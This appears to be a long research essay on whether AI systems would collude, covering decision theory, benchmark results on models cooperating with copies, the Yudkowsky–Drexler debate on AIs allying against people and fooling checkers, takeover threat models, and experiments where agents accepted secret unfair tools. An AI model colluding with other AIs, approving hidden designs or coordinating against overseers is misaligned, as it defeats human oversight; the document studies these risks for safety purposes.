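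According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that it would be best to learn it had chosen. Learning that it had cooperated would be good news, because its twin would then probably have cooperated too. *Logical decision theory* is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were choosing the output of every copy of its decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out one member of this family and compares such agents to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees one add two numbers knows what the other will display for the same sum. An agent deciding what its procedure will output should therefore assume that its twin's procedure will output the same.

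The logical view doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist may refuse to smoke because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a mistake, because the lesion isn't carrying out the smoker's reasoning. Two AIs might likewise behave alike merely because they picked up the same habits from the same training data. On the logical view, their similarity is a reason to cooperate only if the same computation determines both of their choices.

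Causal decision theorists usually answer the charge that their twins end up poor by discussing *Newcomb's problem*, which has the same structure. A player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of this choice argue that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could equally reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, they say, and nobody would conclude that people should choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people choose, not to how they choose it, and anyone can choose one box.

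Philosophers haven't settled this dispute. Some AI researchers side against the causal view. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that an agent that is part of the world it predicts can rationally treat its own deliberation as evidence about similar agents. But collusion between copies may not depend much on who is right. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box if offered the chance before the prediction. For the same reason, an AI that followed causal decision theory would want to bind itself to cooperate with its copies before it was copied. It could also use program equilibrium, which requires no unusual decision theory.

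### How similar is similar enough

Real agents are rarely perfect twins, so it matters how similar they are. Two simple models give quite different thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma in the table.

In the *matching model*, B makes the same move as A with probability *p*, whichever move A makes. If A cooperates, A gets 3 when B matches and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*p*. If A defects, A gets 1 when B matches and 5 otherwise, for an average of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. A does better on average by cooperating when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

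In the *copying model*, B runs A's decision procedure with probability *q* and otherwise defects. If A cooperates, A gets 3*q* on average. If A defects, A gets 1, because B defects whether or not it is a copy. Cooperating therefore gives A a higher average payoff when *q* is greater than 1/3.

The thresholds differ because the models make different assumptions about when B's choice can differ from A's. In the matching model, B cooperates if it fails to match A's defection, so defecting gives A some chance of getting 5. In the copying model, B never cooperates when A defects, so A gives up less by cooperating.

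The two probabilities also measure different things. A player who tosses a coin matches A's move half the time without resembling A at all. Suppose B runs A's procedure with probability 3/7 and otherwise tosses a coin. B then matches A with probability 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7, which is exactly the threshold in the matching model. If players who aren't copies always cooperate, *q* has to exceed 1/2 for A to do better by cooperating. The more likely these players are to cooperate, the more certain A has to be that it faces a copy, because A gains more by defecting against a player who cooperates.

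A causal decision theorist would reject both calculations. She would say that B cooperates with some probability *r*, which A's choice can't change. Cooperating then gives A 3*r* and defecting gives 1 + 4*r*, which is always more.

### A billion von Neumanns

In the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, one commenter imagined that instead of training language models, people had scanned the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann and were running billions of copies of him on servers around the world. The commenter asked what would happen if the copies decided it would be better if they were in charge.

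The sceptic who had opened the discussion doubted that even near-copies would easily cooperate, and replied that the AIs would not decide anything collectively. The sceptic thought most would probably side with their makers or their closest colleagues.

Who is right depends on what the copies want, which is separate from how they reason. If they all want the same thing for the world, such as government by mathematicians, they have the same payoffs, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma and only need to settle on a plan and a time. If each wants to rule the world himself, their goals sound identical but conflict, because only one of them can. Superrational copies might still agree to share power, just as the twins cooperate although each wants only her own money. If each copy has become loyal to a different employer, they want different things and may not see their situations as alike. The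 argument that "he will do whatever I do" is then much weaker, because it isn't clear what would count as doing the same thing.

A large plot would also be hard to keep secret. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of warning its employer, independently of the others, a plot among a thousand copies would almost certainly stay secret, but a plot among a million would have only a 37% chance. The copies' similar reasoning would offer little protection, because the leaks would come from the ways they differ.

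Copies of a language model are more alike than the von Neumanns would be after a few years apart. They usually start a job with the same trained network and differ only in what they have read since. But that includes their instructions, which may come from users with opposed interests. Two copies bargaining for a buyer and a seller could reason identically and still aim for different prices. The greater danger is that training might give every copy the same hidden goal. The copies could then work towards it together without superrationality, because none would have a reason to defect.

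### What models do against themselves

Copies of current models don't reliably cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models against themselves in 1,535 scenarios drawn from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. In the scenarios structured as a prisoner's dilemma, both copies cooperated 47% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with itself in 98% of these cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time.

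This cooperation probably had little to do with playing a copy. The opponent in the weapons scenario is a rival state, so a model has no obvious reason to think about playing against itself. In the four models whose reasoning Cobben and colleagues analysed, concern for everyone's welfare was more common when the outcome was good, and maximising one's own payoff was more common when it was bad. Across all the types of game, pairing different models instead of copies lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by only six percentage points on average.

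Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told models that the other player was running the same model. They tested 13 models in games played once without communication, and shuffled the labels of the options so that models that habitually picked the first one wouldn't appear to agree. On their scale, 0 is the worst outcome the players could reach in a symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well in four types, but scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma and two others. These scores compare the models with a theoretical benchmark rather than with their own play against strangers, so they don't show how much knowing about the copy helped.

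Sinishaw and colleagues also found that similarity can be a handicap. In games that reward players for choosing *different* actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome, because both copies made the same choice. Hofstadter had illustrated this difficulty with an imaginary prize that twenty people could win only if exactly one of them claimed it. Identical reasoners can't pick a winner, so the best they can do is each claim the prize with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one claim about 38% of the time. AIs that divided up the work of a plot would need some way to assign roles, such as different serial numbers or a message. In games between teams of two or three copies, which the researchers ran only with the smaller models, most scores fell below 0 once each player had three options.

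Telling a model that the other player has its own name can make it more or less cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models decide over 20 rounds how many of their points to put into a shared pool, which grew by 60% before the two players split it. They told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. Models instructed to prioritise collective welfare contributed less when told they were playing themselves, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more when given selfish instructions and told the same thing. Most of these differences shrank to less than one point out of ten when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons.

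A likely explanation for such mixed results is that a name matters only for what it suggests about the other player's choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel found this in over 200,000 decisions by seven models (*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*). The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. Superrationality would predict this, and it is evidence against loyalty to one's own kind.

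Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the effect of similarity most directly. They told nine LLMs to maximise their own points in a single prisoner's dilemma, and gave them a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs. Players scored 2 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, and a lone defector scored 3. With these scores, the similarity threshold for cooperating is 50% in the copying model and 75% in the matching model.

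Without any information about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning contained both calculations. At 40% similarity, Qwen 3.5 assumed that a player who wasn't copying it would defect, so it expected 0.8 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defected. At 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 assumed in one run that such a player would do the opposite of whatever it did, so it expected 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, and cooperated.

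Two models behaved more like causal decision theorists. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, even 100%. Claude Haiku cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated at higher similarity. In one run at 100%, it reasoned that defecting was the dominant strategy and that an identical player would see this too, taking Hofstadter's second step but reaching the opposite conclusion.

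The models seem to have been calculating, not just responding to friendly wording. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, the threshold in the copying model fell to 20% or 10%, and three of the five models they retested almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. But the models were bad at judging whether a score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. Replacing "similar" with "different", and adjusting the numbers to match, made Gemma 4 defect unless the difference was zero. Someone could therefore invent a similarity score to make such an agent cooperate, and then exploit it.

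More capable models may be more inclined to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. They credit Oesterheld and colleagues with first finding the trend in 2025, using a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Models may act differently when something is at stake than their questionnaire answers suggest, and developers could presumably train the attitude away. Still, if the trend continues, separating AIs will become a weaker safeguard against collusion. A company that uses one AI to check another could instead choose models that reason differently, or avoid telling the checker whose work it is reading.

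### Delegates that share a model

People benefit little from this mechanism directly. They can't know each other's reasoning well enough, and if Hofstadter's friends are typical, most people don't accept the argument. Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't join AIs in such coalitions either.

AI delegates could do better, because two people can use the same model. Kundu and colleagues tested something close to this. They measured how similarly five models answered sets of questions, told the models their similarity scores, and had them play a game in which they could cooperate or defect. The models captured about 72% of the possible gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation when the questions were about moral choices or personality, but almost none of it when the questions came from a very hard academic exam, on which their answers differed a lot.

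But the users still write the instructions. Suppose two firms use the same model, and one secretly tells its delegate to defect whatever happens. The other firm's delegate thinks it is facing a copy and cooperates, so the cheating firm gets 5. Each firm therefore faces the original prisoner's dilemma when it writes its instructions, and the firms are not copies of each other. The company that runs the model could solve this by confirming to both firms that their delegates had received the same instructions. The firms would then rely on a third party they both trusted, as people already do when they sign a contract in front of a notary.

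The mechanism also works best when both sides are in the same position. In the earlier territorial dispute, the stronger state should get between 60 and 80. Two copies of one model might both think of 70, but similar reasoning does not guarantee this, and the side with more to lose could object. Rival governments may also refuse to use the same model, especially if one of them controls the company that makes it.

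Even faithful delegates could use their similarity against other people. In one game that Kundu and colleagues tested, two sellers each name a price, and each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. Cooperating means keeping the price high. Gemini and DeepSeek again cooperated when they were told that the other seller was very similar, although DeepSeek mostly stopped cooperating at 100% similarity. Each model followed its instructions, but in a real market customers would have paid higher prices, even though the sellers never exchanged a message.

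If the shared model is unfaithful, both users have the same problem. If two governments used different AI advisers, each adviser might tell its government that the other's AI was behaving strangely. Governments using copies of one adviser would lose this check, because whatever led one copy to deceive its government would probably lead the other to do the same.

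## Whether AIs would ally with each other and exclude people

Two copies of one model might collude because they share a flaw. To avoid this, people could have AIs with different goals watch each other, in the hope that they would have no reason to protect one another. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once the AIs are capable enough. Drexler thinks it could work, and the two have argued about it directly.

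### Twenty superintelligences

Yudkowsky set out his argument in *AGI Ruin* and defended it in an online exchange with Drexler. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Twenty superintelligences with different goals would all do better by cooperating with each other than by fighting.
2. They can model each other well enough to know which of the others would keep a deal.
3. People can't model them in this way.
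4. So the twenty form a coalition without people.

In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs for danger. Secretly, the designer wants to turn the universe into staples and the checker wants to turn it into paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a very good reason to approve. The designer could also hide the code for a new AI inside the design, one that would divide everything between the two of them. A superhuman checker would recognise this offer, which the engineers would miss.

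There may never be twenty such AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a single AI could plausibly get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. But a close race is also plausible. *AI 2027* imagined one dominant American company, while AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a leader with two rivals only a month behind.

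### Whether AIs with different goals have anything to gain

Some critics reject premise (1). They argue that AIs with different long-term goals all want the same resources, so whatever one gains another loses. A contest like this is a *constant-sum game*, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so no agreement can make both players better off.

Suppose two AIs, X and Y, each care only about how much of the universe they get.

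| Outcome | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two outcomes alone would make a constant-sum game, but the third has a lower total payoff. Both AIs would rather get rid of people and toss a coin for the universe, which is worth 0.5 to each, than let people shut them both down. They would not share this preference if each thought the other's victory was as bad as its own was good, because the coin toss would then be worth the same to each as both being shut down. Yudkowsky accepts that AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he thinks building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than developers have.

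A better objection from one of the critics is that people, if they still have some power, are a third contender, and X could ally with them against Y. Suppose X, Y and people are equally strong, any two of them can defeat the third, and the winners divide 100 units of resources. If X and Y agree on 50 each, people can offer X 60 and keep 40. Y would then get nothing, so it might offer people 50 to change sides. No matter how the winners divide the 100 units, the loser can offer one of them a better deal.

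Premise (1) therefore implies that some alliance would benefit its members, but not that the allies would both be AIs. That depends largely on which parties can believe each other's offers. It also depends on how strong people still are, because an AI gains little from an ally that cannot help it win.

### Asymmetric verification

Yudkowsky expects AIs to ally with each other rather than with people because of premises (2) and (3). In his argument, AIs cooperate because each can tell whether the others would keep a deal, not out of loyalty. People cannot check an AI's promise, or make a promise that an AI can check in the same way. This asymmetric verification is the strongest reason to expect AIs to collude without also expecting them to help people agree. An AI that could reach a firm deal with another AI in seconds might be no better than today's systems at proving to a minister that it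 was telling the truth.

Yudkowsky adds that people who could inspect AIs well enough to join their deals wouldn't need to play them off against each other. They could negotiate with a single AI, or build one they knew would cooperate.

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on mind-reading. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribesman offers to lead one into a trap on the other's behalf. But the nations' representatives meet each other much more often than they meet him. They soon work out what he is planning and use his offer as a bargaining chip in their talks, and the threatened nation makes a counter-offer that he can't match. The nations exclude the tribe simply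 because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail.

This version needs weaker assumptions, since AIs can already exchange text much faster than people can read it. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because people who are still in control can limit how often AIs talk to each other, while the tribesman couldn't limit contact between the two nations.

Asymmetric verification might also divide the AIs. In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen Culp doubts that the leading American and Chinese AIs in that story could build a successor together, because the weaker one couldn't tell whether the stronger was cheating. Suppose a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger in control, and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker in control. Both would do better with a lottery that had an 80% chance of deleting the weaker AI and a 20% chance of deleting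 the stronger. But Culp points out that someone has to run the lottery and make sure the loser is deleted, and no third party is powerful enough to do that. An alliance among AIs of similar ability is therefore more plausible than one that includes all twenty. The weaker AIs would be in much the same position as people and might have good reason to warn them.

People would also be better placed if some of the twenty AIs were faithful. If each had an independent 10% chance of being faithful, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was, and it could inspect the others on people's behalf. But people would have difficulty knowing which one to believe, since every unfaithful AI would also claim to be faithful.

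A reply to Ruthenis argues that AIs only partly aligned with people would still tend to ally with each other, because human interests are what they have in common. For instance, if one AI wanted to keep people alive but without pleasure, and another wanted to keep them alive with far more pleasure than they would choose, the obvious compromise would be to leave people as they are. People would fare much better than if they went extinct, but they would have no part in the bargain.

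People can sometimes judge whether to trust an AI by its past behavior, as they do with shops and banks, without looking inside its mind. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AIs that would let people and AIs make many small trades that benefit both. Each side could then judge the other by its record. But a record of small trades only shows how an AI behaves when cheating would gain it little. An unfaithful AI would have strong reason to keep its contracts until it could take everything at once.

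### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler replies that people can choose the conditions under which AIs work, and that many of the choices that make collusion harder are good engineering anyway. He is thinking of systems in which some AIs propose answers to difficult questions and others criticise them. The table summarises his conditions and gives a way to arrange each.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | How to make it harder |
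|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few AIs have to take part | Many have to take part | Get competing answers from many AIs |
| Informers | The plot can survive them | One is enough to ruin it | Let any critic raise the alarm |
| Similarity | AIs share a history and goals | They have different histories and opposing tasks | Reward critics for finding faults |
| Communication | Any two AIs can talk | Few channels exist | Connect only AIs that need each other's work |
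| Repetition | AIs meet often and see each other's moves | Each decides once | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier tasks |
| Knowledge | All the AIs know their situation | They know little about it | Tell each AI only what its task requires |

How much extra AIs protect against collusion depends heavily on how similar they are. Suppose twenty AIs could join a plot that a single informer would ruin, and each has a 5% chance of informing. If they choose independently, the chance that nobody informs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If their choices are fully correlated, so that either all of them inform or none does, it is 95%. Twenty copies of one model may therefore be hardly safer than one. If the twenty are five copies each of four independent models, and copies always choose alike, the chance is 81%. Making each AI more willing to inform also helps much more when they are independent. If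 each had a 20% chance of informing, the plot would stay secret only about 1% of the time with independent AIs, compared with 80% with fully correlated ones.

These figures assume that people believe the informer. If people act on only half of all warnings, chosen at random, the plot among independent AIs that each have a 5% chance of informing succeeds 60% of the time instead of 36%. Unfaithful AIs could make this worse by raising false alarms until people stopped listening. Asymmetric verification is therefore a problem for Drexler's approach too, though a smaller one, because people don't need to know whether an informer is honest if it can show them something they can check, such as a hidden component in a design.

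The figures also hold only if the plot needs all twenty AIs. Dictators often purge their inner circles because a rebel in a large circle has a better chance of finding enough supporters for a coup. If any five of the twenty AIs could take over, adding more AIs would add potential plotters as well as potential informers.

An AI also needs a reason to inform on other AIs. On another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares picture a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can seize the chest.

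Suppose everything in the world is worth 100, and twenty AIs plot to take it all and split it equally. Each would get 5, so an AI that thinks the plot will succeed with probability *q* can expect 5*q* from keeping quiet. A reward of 2 would persuade it to inform only if *q* is below 40%. A reward of 10 would be enough even if the plot were certain to succeed without an informer. People could therefore offer an AI more than it could expect from the plot, but the offer would work only if they could still stop the plot once warned and the AI trusted them to give the reward.

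Much of the exchange was about the burden of proof. Drexler complained that researchers had abandoned a whole class of designs because of general remarks about what smart entities would do. He said they would need "something like a theorem" to justify that. Ruling out the whole class requires showing that AIs would collude under every design in it, so one failed design doesn't refute Drexler, who needs only one practical design under which they wouldn't collude. One reader objected that researchers have to choose what to work on based on what will probably succeed, and that copies of one model will probably collude. Drexler answered that people should treat copies as a single source of information. They could also rerun a copy from a saved state as often as they liked, changing the circumstances each time, which makes lying riskier for it.

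Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't expect a formal proof and that some possible sets of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor. He could also believe that fairly weak AIs built with current methods would fail to cooperate. But he returned to his objection that weak AIs couldn't stop someone else from building a lethal one. Drexler proposed using the weak AIs to design and test defences, and building these before stronger AIs arrived. By this point, they disagreed more about whether AIs too weak to collude could protect anyone than about collusion itself.

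Yudkowsky's other objection was that AIs built to catch each other lying have to be good at thinking about deception, a skill they would also need to collude. This is a real drawback of Drexler's approach, since training AIs to be better critics could also make them better at colluding. Yudkowsky thought it less dangerous, though still probably fatal, to build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds.

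Drexler is right that nobody has shown that collusion is inevitable. But even if a safe design exists, companies may not use it. They have commercial reasons to build AIs that remember earlier work, use the internet and talk freely to each other, all of which make collusion easier.

### Whether the law would protect people

Several AIs that didn't merge or fight would need some way to settle disputes. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that such a system could also protect people. He wrote that someone choosing a country to retire to cares mostly about whether its inhabitants respect property and little about their values, because a retiree has few skills to offer and lives on savings. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, people could live comfortably on a small share of a very rich economy.

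Dai wrote *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* partly in reply to Hanson, since AIs that could merge wouldn't need such a law. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs that did need one could still exclude people from it. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob the neighbours. European states had treaties with each other, but these did little to protect the peoples whose land the states divided up.

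A newer defence of Hanson's idea relies on fear of setting a precedent. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that if taking property by force became normal, every owner would worry about being next. This argument weakens as people's share of property grows. Suppose all the property in the world is worth 100, people own 5, and twenty AIs own 4.75 each. If the AIs took everything from people and shared it equally, each would have 5. They would lose on average if this gave each of them more than a 5% chance of later losing everything in the same way. But if people owned 95 and each AI owned 0.25, taking it all would make each AI twenty times as rich. The AIs would gain on average unless the chance of later losing everything was above 95%.

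Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for retirees who own little. It is weakest when the less powerful side owns most of the property, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. People would be in roughly that position at first, when they would own almost everything and AIs might already be able to take it. For this earlier period, Hanson argues separately that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, both sides gain from being productive partners under a law they accept, which gives AIs a reason to keep it.

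The hen comparison also assumes that AIs can tell in advance whether they will be outclassed. An AI that expected much more capable successors might want a rule that protected the outclassed, because it would soon be one of them. Writing about *AI 2027*, Culp similarly suggests that an AI that hadn't solved the alignment problem might secretly delay the development of its replacement. But an AI that could build a successor it trusted wouldn't need a general rule.

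### Whether people would see it coming

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than people do, but he expects this ability to improve gradually and to vary among AIs. AIs would then act together in larger and larger groups, and people would notice the harm while it was still limited and could pull back. He also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating. If he is right, people will never have to deal with a perfectly united coalition of AIs while people are still in charge.

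Barnett also doubts that better coordination within one group necessarily destroys a legal system. Even the powerful usually lose less by working within the law than by fighting, and societies have long contained groups whose members cooperate more closely with each other than with outsiders.

Barnett reasonably corrects arguments that go straight from today's AIs to flawless ones. But an ability can grow smoothly while its effects appear suddenly. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, a small increase in the information programs had about each other turned universal defection into full cooperation. AIs might also obey human law for years, then agree on new rules as soon as their combined power exceeded that of people. Their behaviour would not have to change before then, so people might notice little. People who did notice would still have to agree with each other to pull back, which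 might mean giving up a great deal.

### Why people and AIs might fail to make a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein considers AIs about as powerful as people, not superintelligences. He argues that the usual reasons states fight when a deal would be better for both, as in the earlier territorial dispute, would apply especially strongly between people and AIs.

One reason is that each side would find it hard to judge who would win. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory, and there have been no wars between people and AIs to learn from. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many would assume that AIs can never be more than tools, and people who are certain of winning see no need to bargain.

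A more serious problem is that AIs keep improving. Suppose people and a group of AIs have 100 units a year to divide for ten years. A war would give the winner everything, but it would destroy a fifth of each year's total. People would win with probability 0.6 if the war started now, but only 0.2 if it started next year or later.

Fighting now would give people 480 units on average (0.6 × 80 × 10). If they keep the peace, they can get at most all 100 units in the first year. From the second year on, the AIs could expect 64 a year from fighting (0.8 × 80), so they would demand at least that much and leave people at most 36. This adds up to 424 over ten years, so people do better by attacking at once. An equal split every year would give each side 500, and the AIs can expect only 320 from a war now. Both sides would therefore prefer the equal split, but the AIs have no way to bind themselves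 to it.

Some of the deals that people would most want also shift power between people and AIs. If AIs accept an off switch, they become weaker and can expect worse terms in every later negotiation. People weaken their own position in the same way if they allow AIs to improve themselves.

Goldstein's third reason concerns the unwritten limits that enemies often observe when fighting, such as stopping at a river or sparing civilians. They observe these limits because each side has something similar to lose, but AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In one of his examples, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the side that attacks without limit gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore better only for a side that is more than 50% confident that the other will too.

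Two AIs would face some of these obstacles in a milder form. They might be able to measure each other's abilities, and each would have data centres that the other could threaten. But they could improve at different speeds, and the one falling behind would have the same reason to strike early. A fast race could therefore break up alliances between AIs as well as deals between AIs and people, unless the AIs had a reliable way to commit to their agreements.

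Goldstein doesn't think AIs would need a government to act together. They could vote online, pool money in cryptocurrencies and use cyberattacks to punish AIs that refused to contribute. He illustrates the value of making this harder with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. Like Drexler, Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways from each other. He also suggests designing AIs to analyse information as people do, so that people and AIs would agree more often about who would win a war. These aims partly conflict, because AIs that all reasoned like people would also reason in fairly similar ways to each other.

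### Conquerors who fought each other

All of these arguments treat an alliance among AIs as the main danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, argued in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that conquerors can succeed without being united. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no legal authority. During his campaign, he had to leave the Aztec capital to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and the conquistadors fought a civil war among themselves before the conquest was complete. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal despite opposition from Portuguese rivals.

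The conquistadors succeeded largely by finding local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next. An AI could start the same way, without help from any other AI, by advising one human faction against another.

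Some readers objected that the main cause of the conquests was disease, which killed a large part of the native population. Kokotajlo at first added that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. Afonso's case supports him to some extent, since neither plague nor civil war contributed to his success. But three conquests from one short period are weak evidence about AI, and Kokotajlo says they are only suggestive. He also supposes that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered, so coordination may still have helped them.

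If Kokotajlo is right, AIs could take over without being especially good at reaching agreements, so someone can consistently fear a takeover and doubt that AI will help people agree. His examples also give people more reason to reach agreements with each other. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs to fight on his side, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. A government that accepted an AI's help against its rivals could be making the same mistake. If governments agreed beforehand to refuse such offers, the AI would have far fewer allies to recruit.

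## What AI agents have done when they could collude

Nobody can test Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers gave many weaker AIs a chance to collude. Most of these AIs were *agents*, language models that act over many steps, such as sending messages, setting prices or writing code. To collude, an agent has to be both able and willing, and most experiments measure one much better than the other. A model may accept an invitation to cheat but be bad at cheating, or it may carry out a plot well but only because the researchers told it to.

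### Offers of a secret advantage

The most direct way to test a model's willingness to collude is to offer it an unfair advantage that it can refuse. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested twelve models this way in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. Losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze each other for five steps.

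Zeng and Rudzicz offered one player a tool, which was either a private channel to another player or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted an invitation to use it. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. There was no penalty for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But accepting a tool did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hints and then chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude turned down every invitation, so GPT-4.1 formed an alliance only 3% of the time.

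Some of this willingness came from the instruction to win. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling models to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the private channel. The eight open-weight models accepted as often as before.

The wording of the offer mattered even more. The table shows how often four of the models accepted the private channel under each of the six descriptions.

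| Description of the private channel | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair (the original offer) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral, with no mention of unfairness or opponents to beat | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Original, but not presented as coming from the game's designer | 0% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Original, without calling the advantage unfair | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
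| Raises ethical concerns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Raises ethical concerns and warns of penalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42% |

Both models that had refused the original offer often accepted the same channel when it was described neutrally. Some newer models behaved similarly. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time when it was openly described as unfair and every time when the description was neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it under the unfair description and always did under the neutral one. Claude Opus 5 was less consistent, always accepting the unfair channel but never the unfair hints.

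Under the neutral wording, the two models took the secret tools at least 49% of the time and harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting anything described neutrally. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout, which is debatable under that wording, because a private channel is arguably reasonable to accept in a game about bluffing, particularly if nobody calls it unfair.

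The evidence on ability is thinner, because only four small models played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players challenged 97.6% of the time before they had a private channel and 30.7% of the time once they had one. They also bluffed slightly more often and scored about 32 points a game instead of 10. Roughly three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge the partner, and four fifths revealed the sender's cards. They worked out this pact themselves, whereas the hints told partners not to challenge each other, so following the hints took obedience more than skill. In Cleanup, the scores of players outside the alliance mostly stopped growing. Even small models can therefore run a simple pact between two players if someone gives them a private channel.

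### Private channels in a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion in teams whose members were supposed to share a goal, and so had a less obvious reason to want secret help than rivals in a game. The agents scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks, or moved patients and supplies between hospitals. The researchers gave two randomly chosen members of each team a private channel, which they presented no differently from the public one, and did not suggest any use for it. They tested 19 models and compared each team with the same team without the channel.

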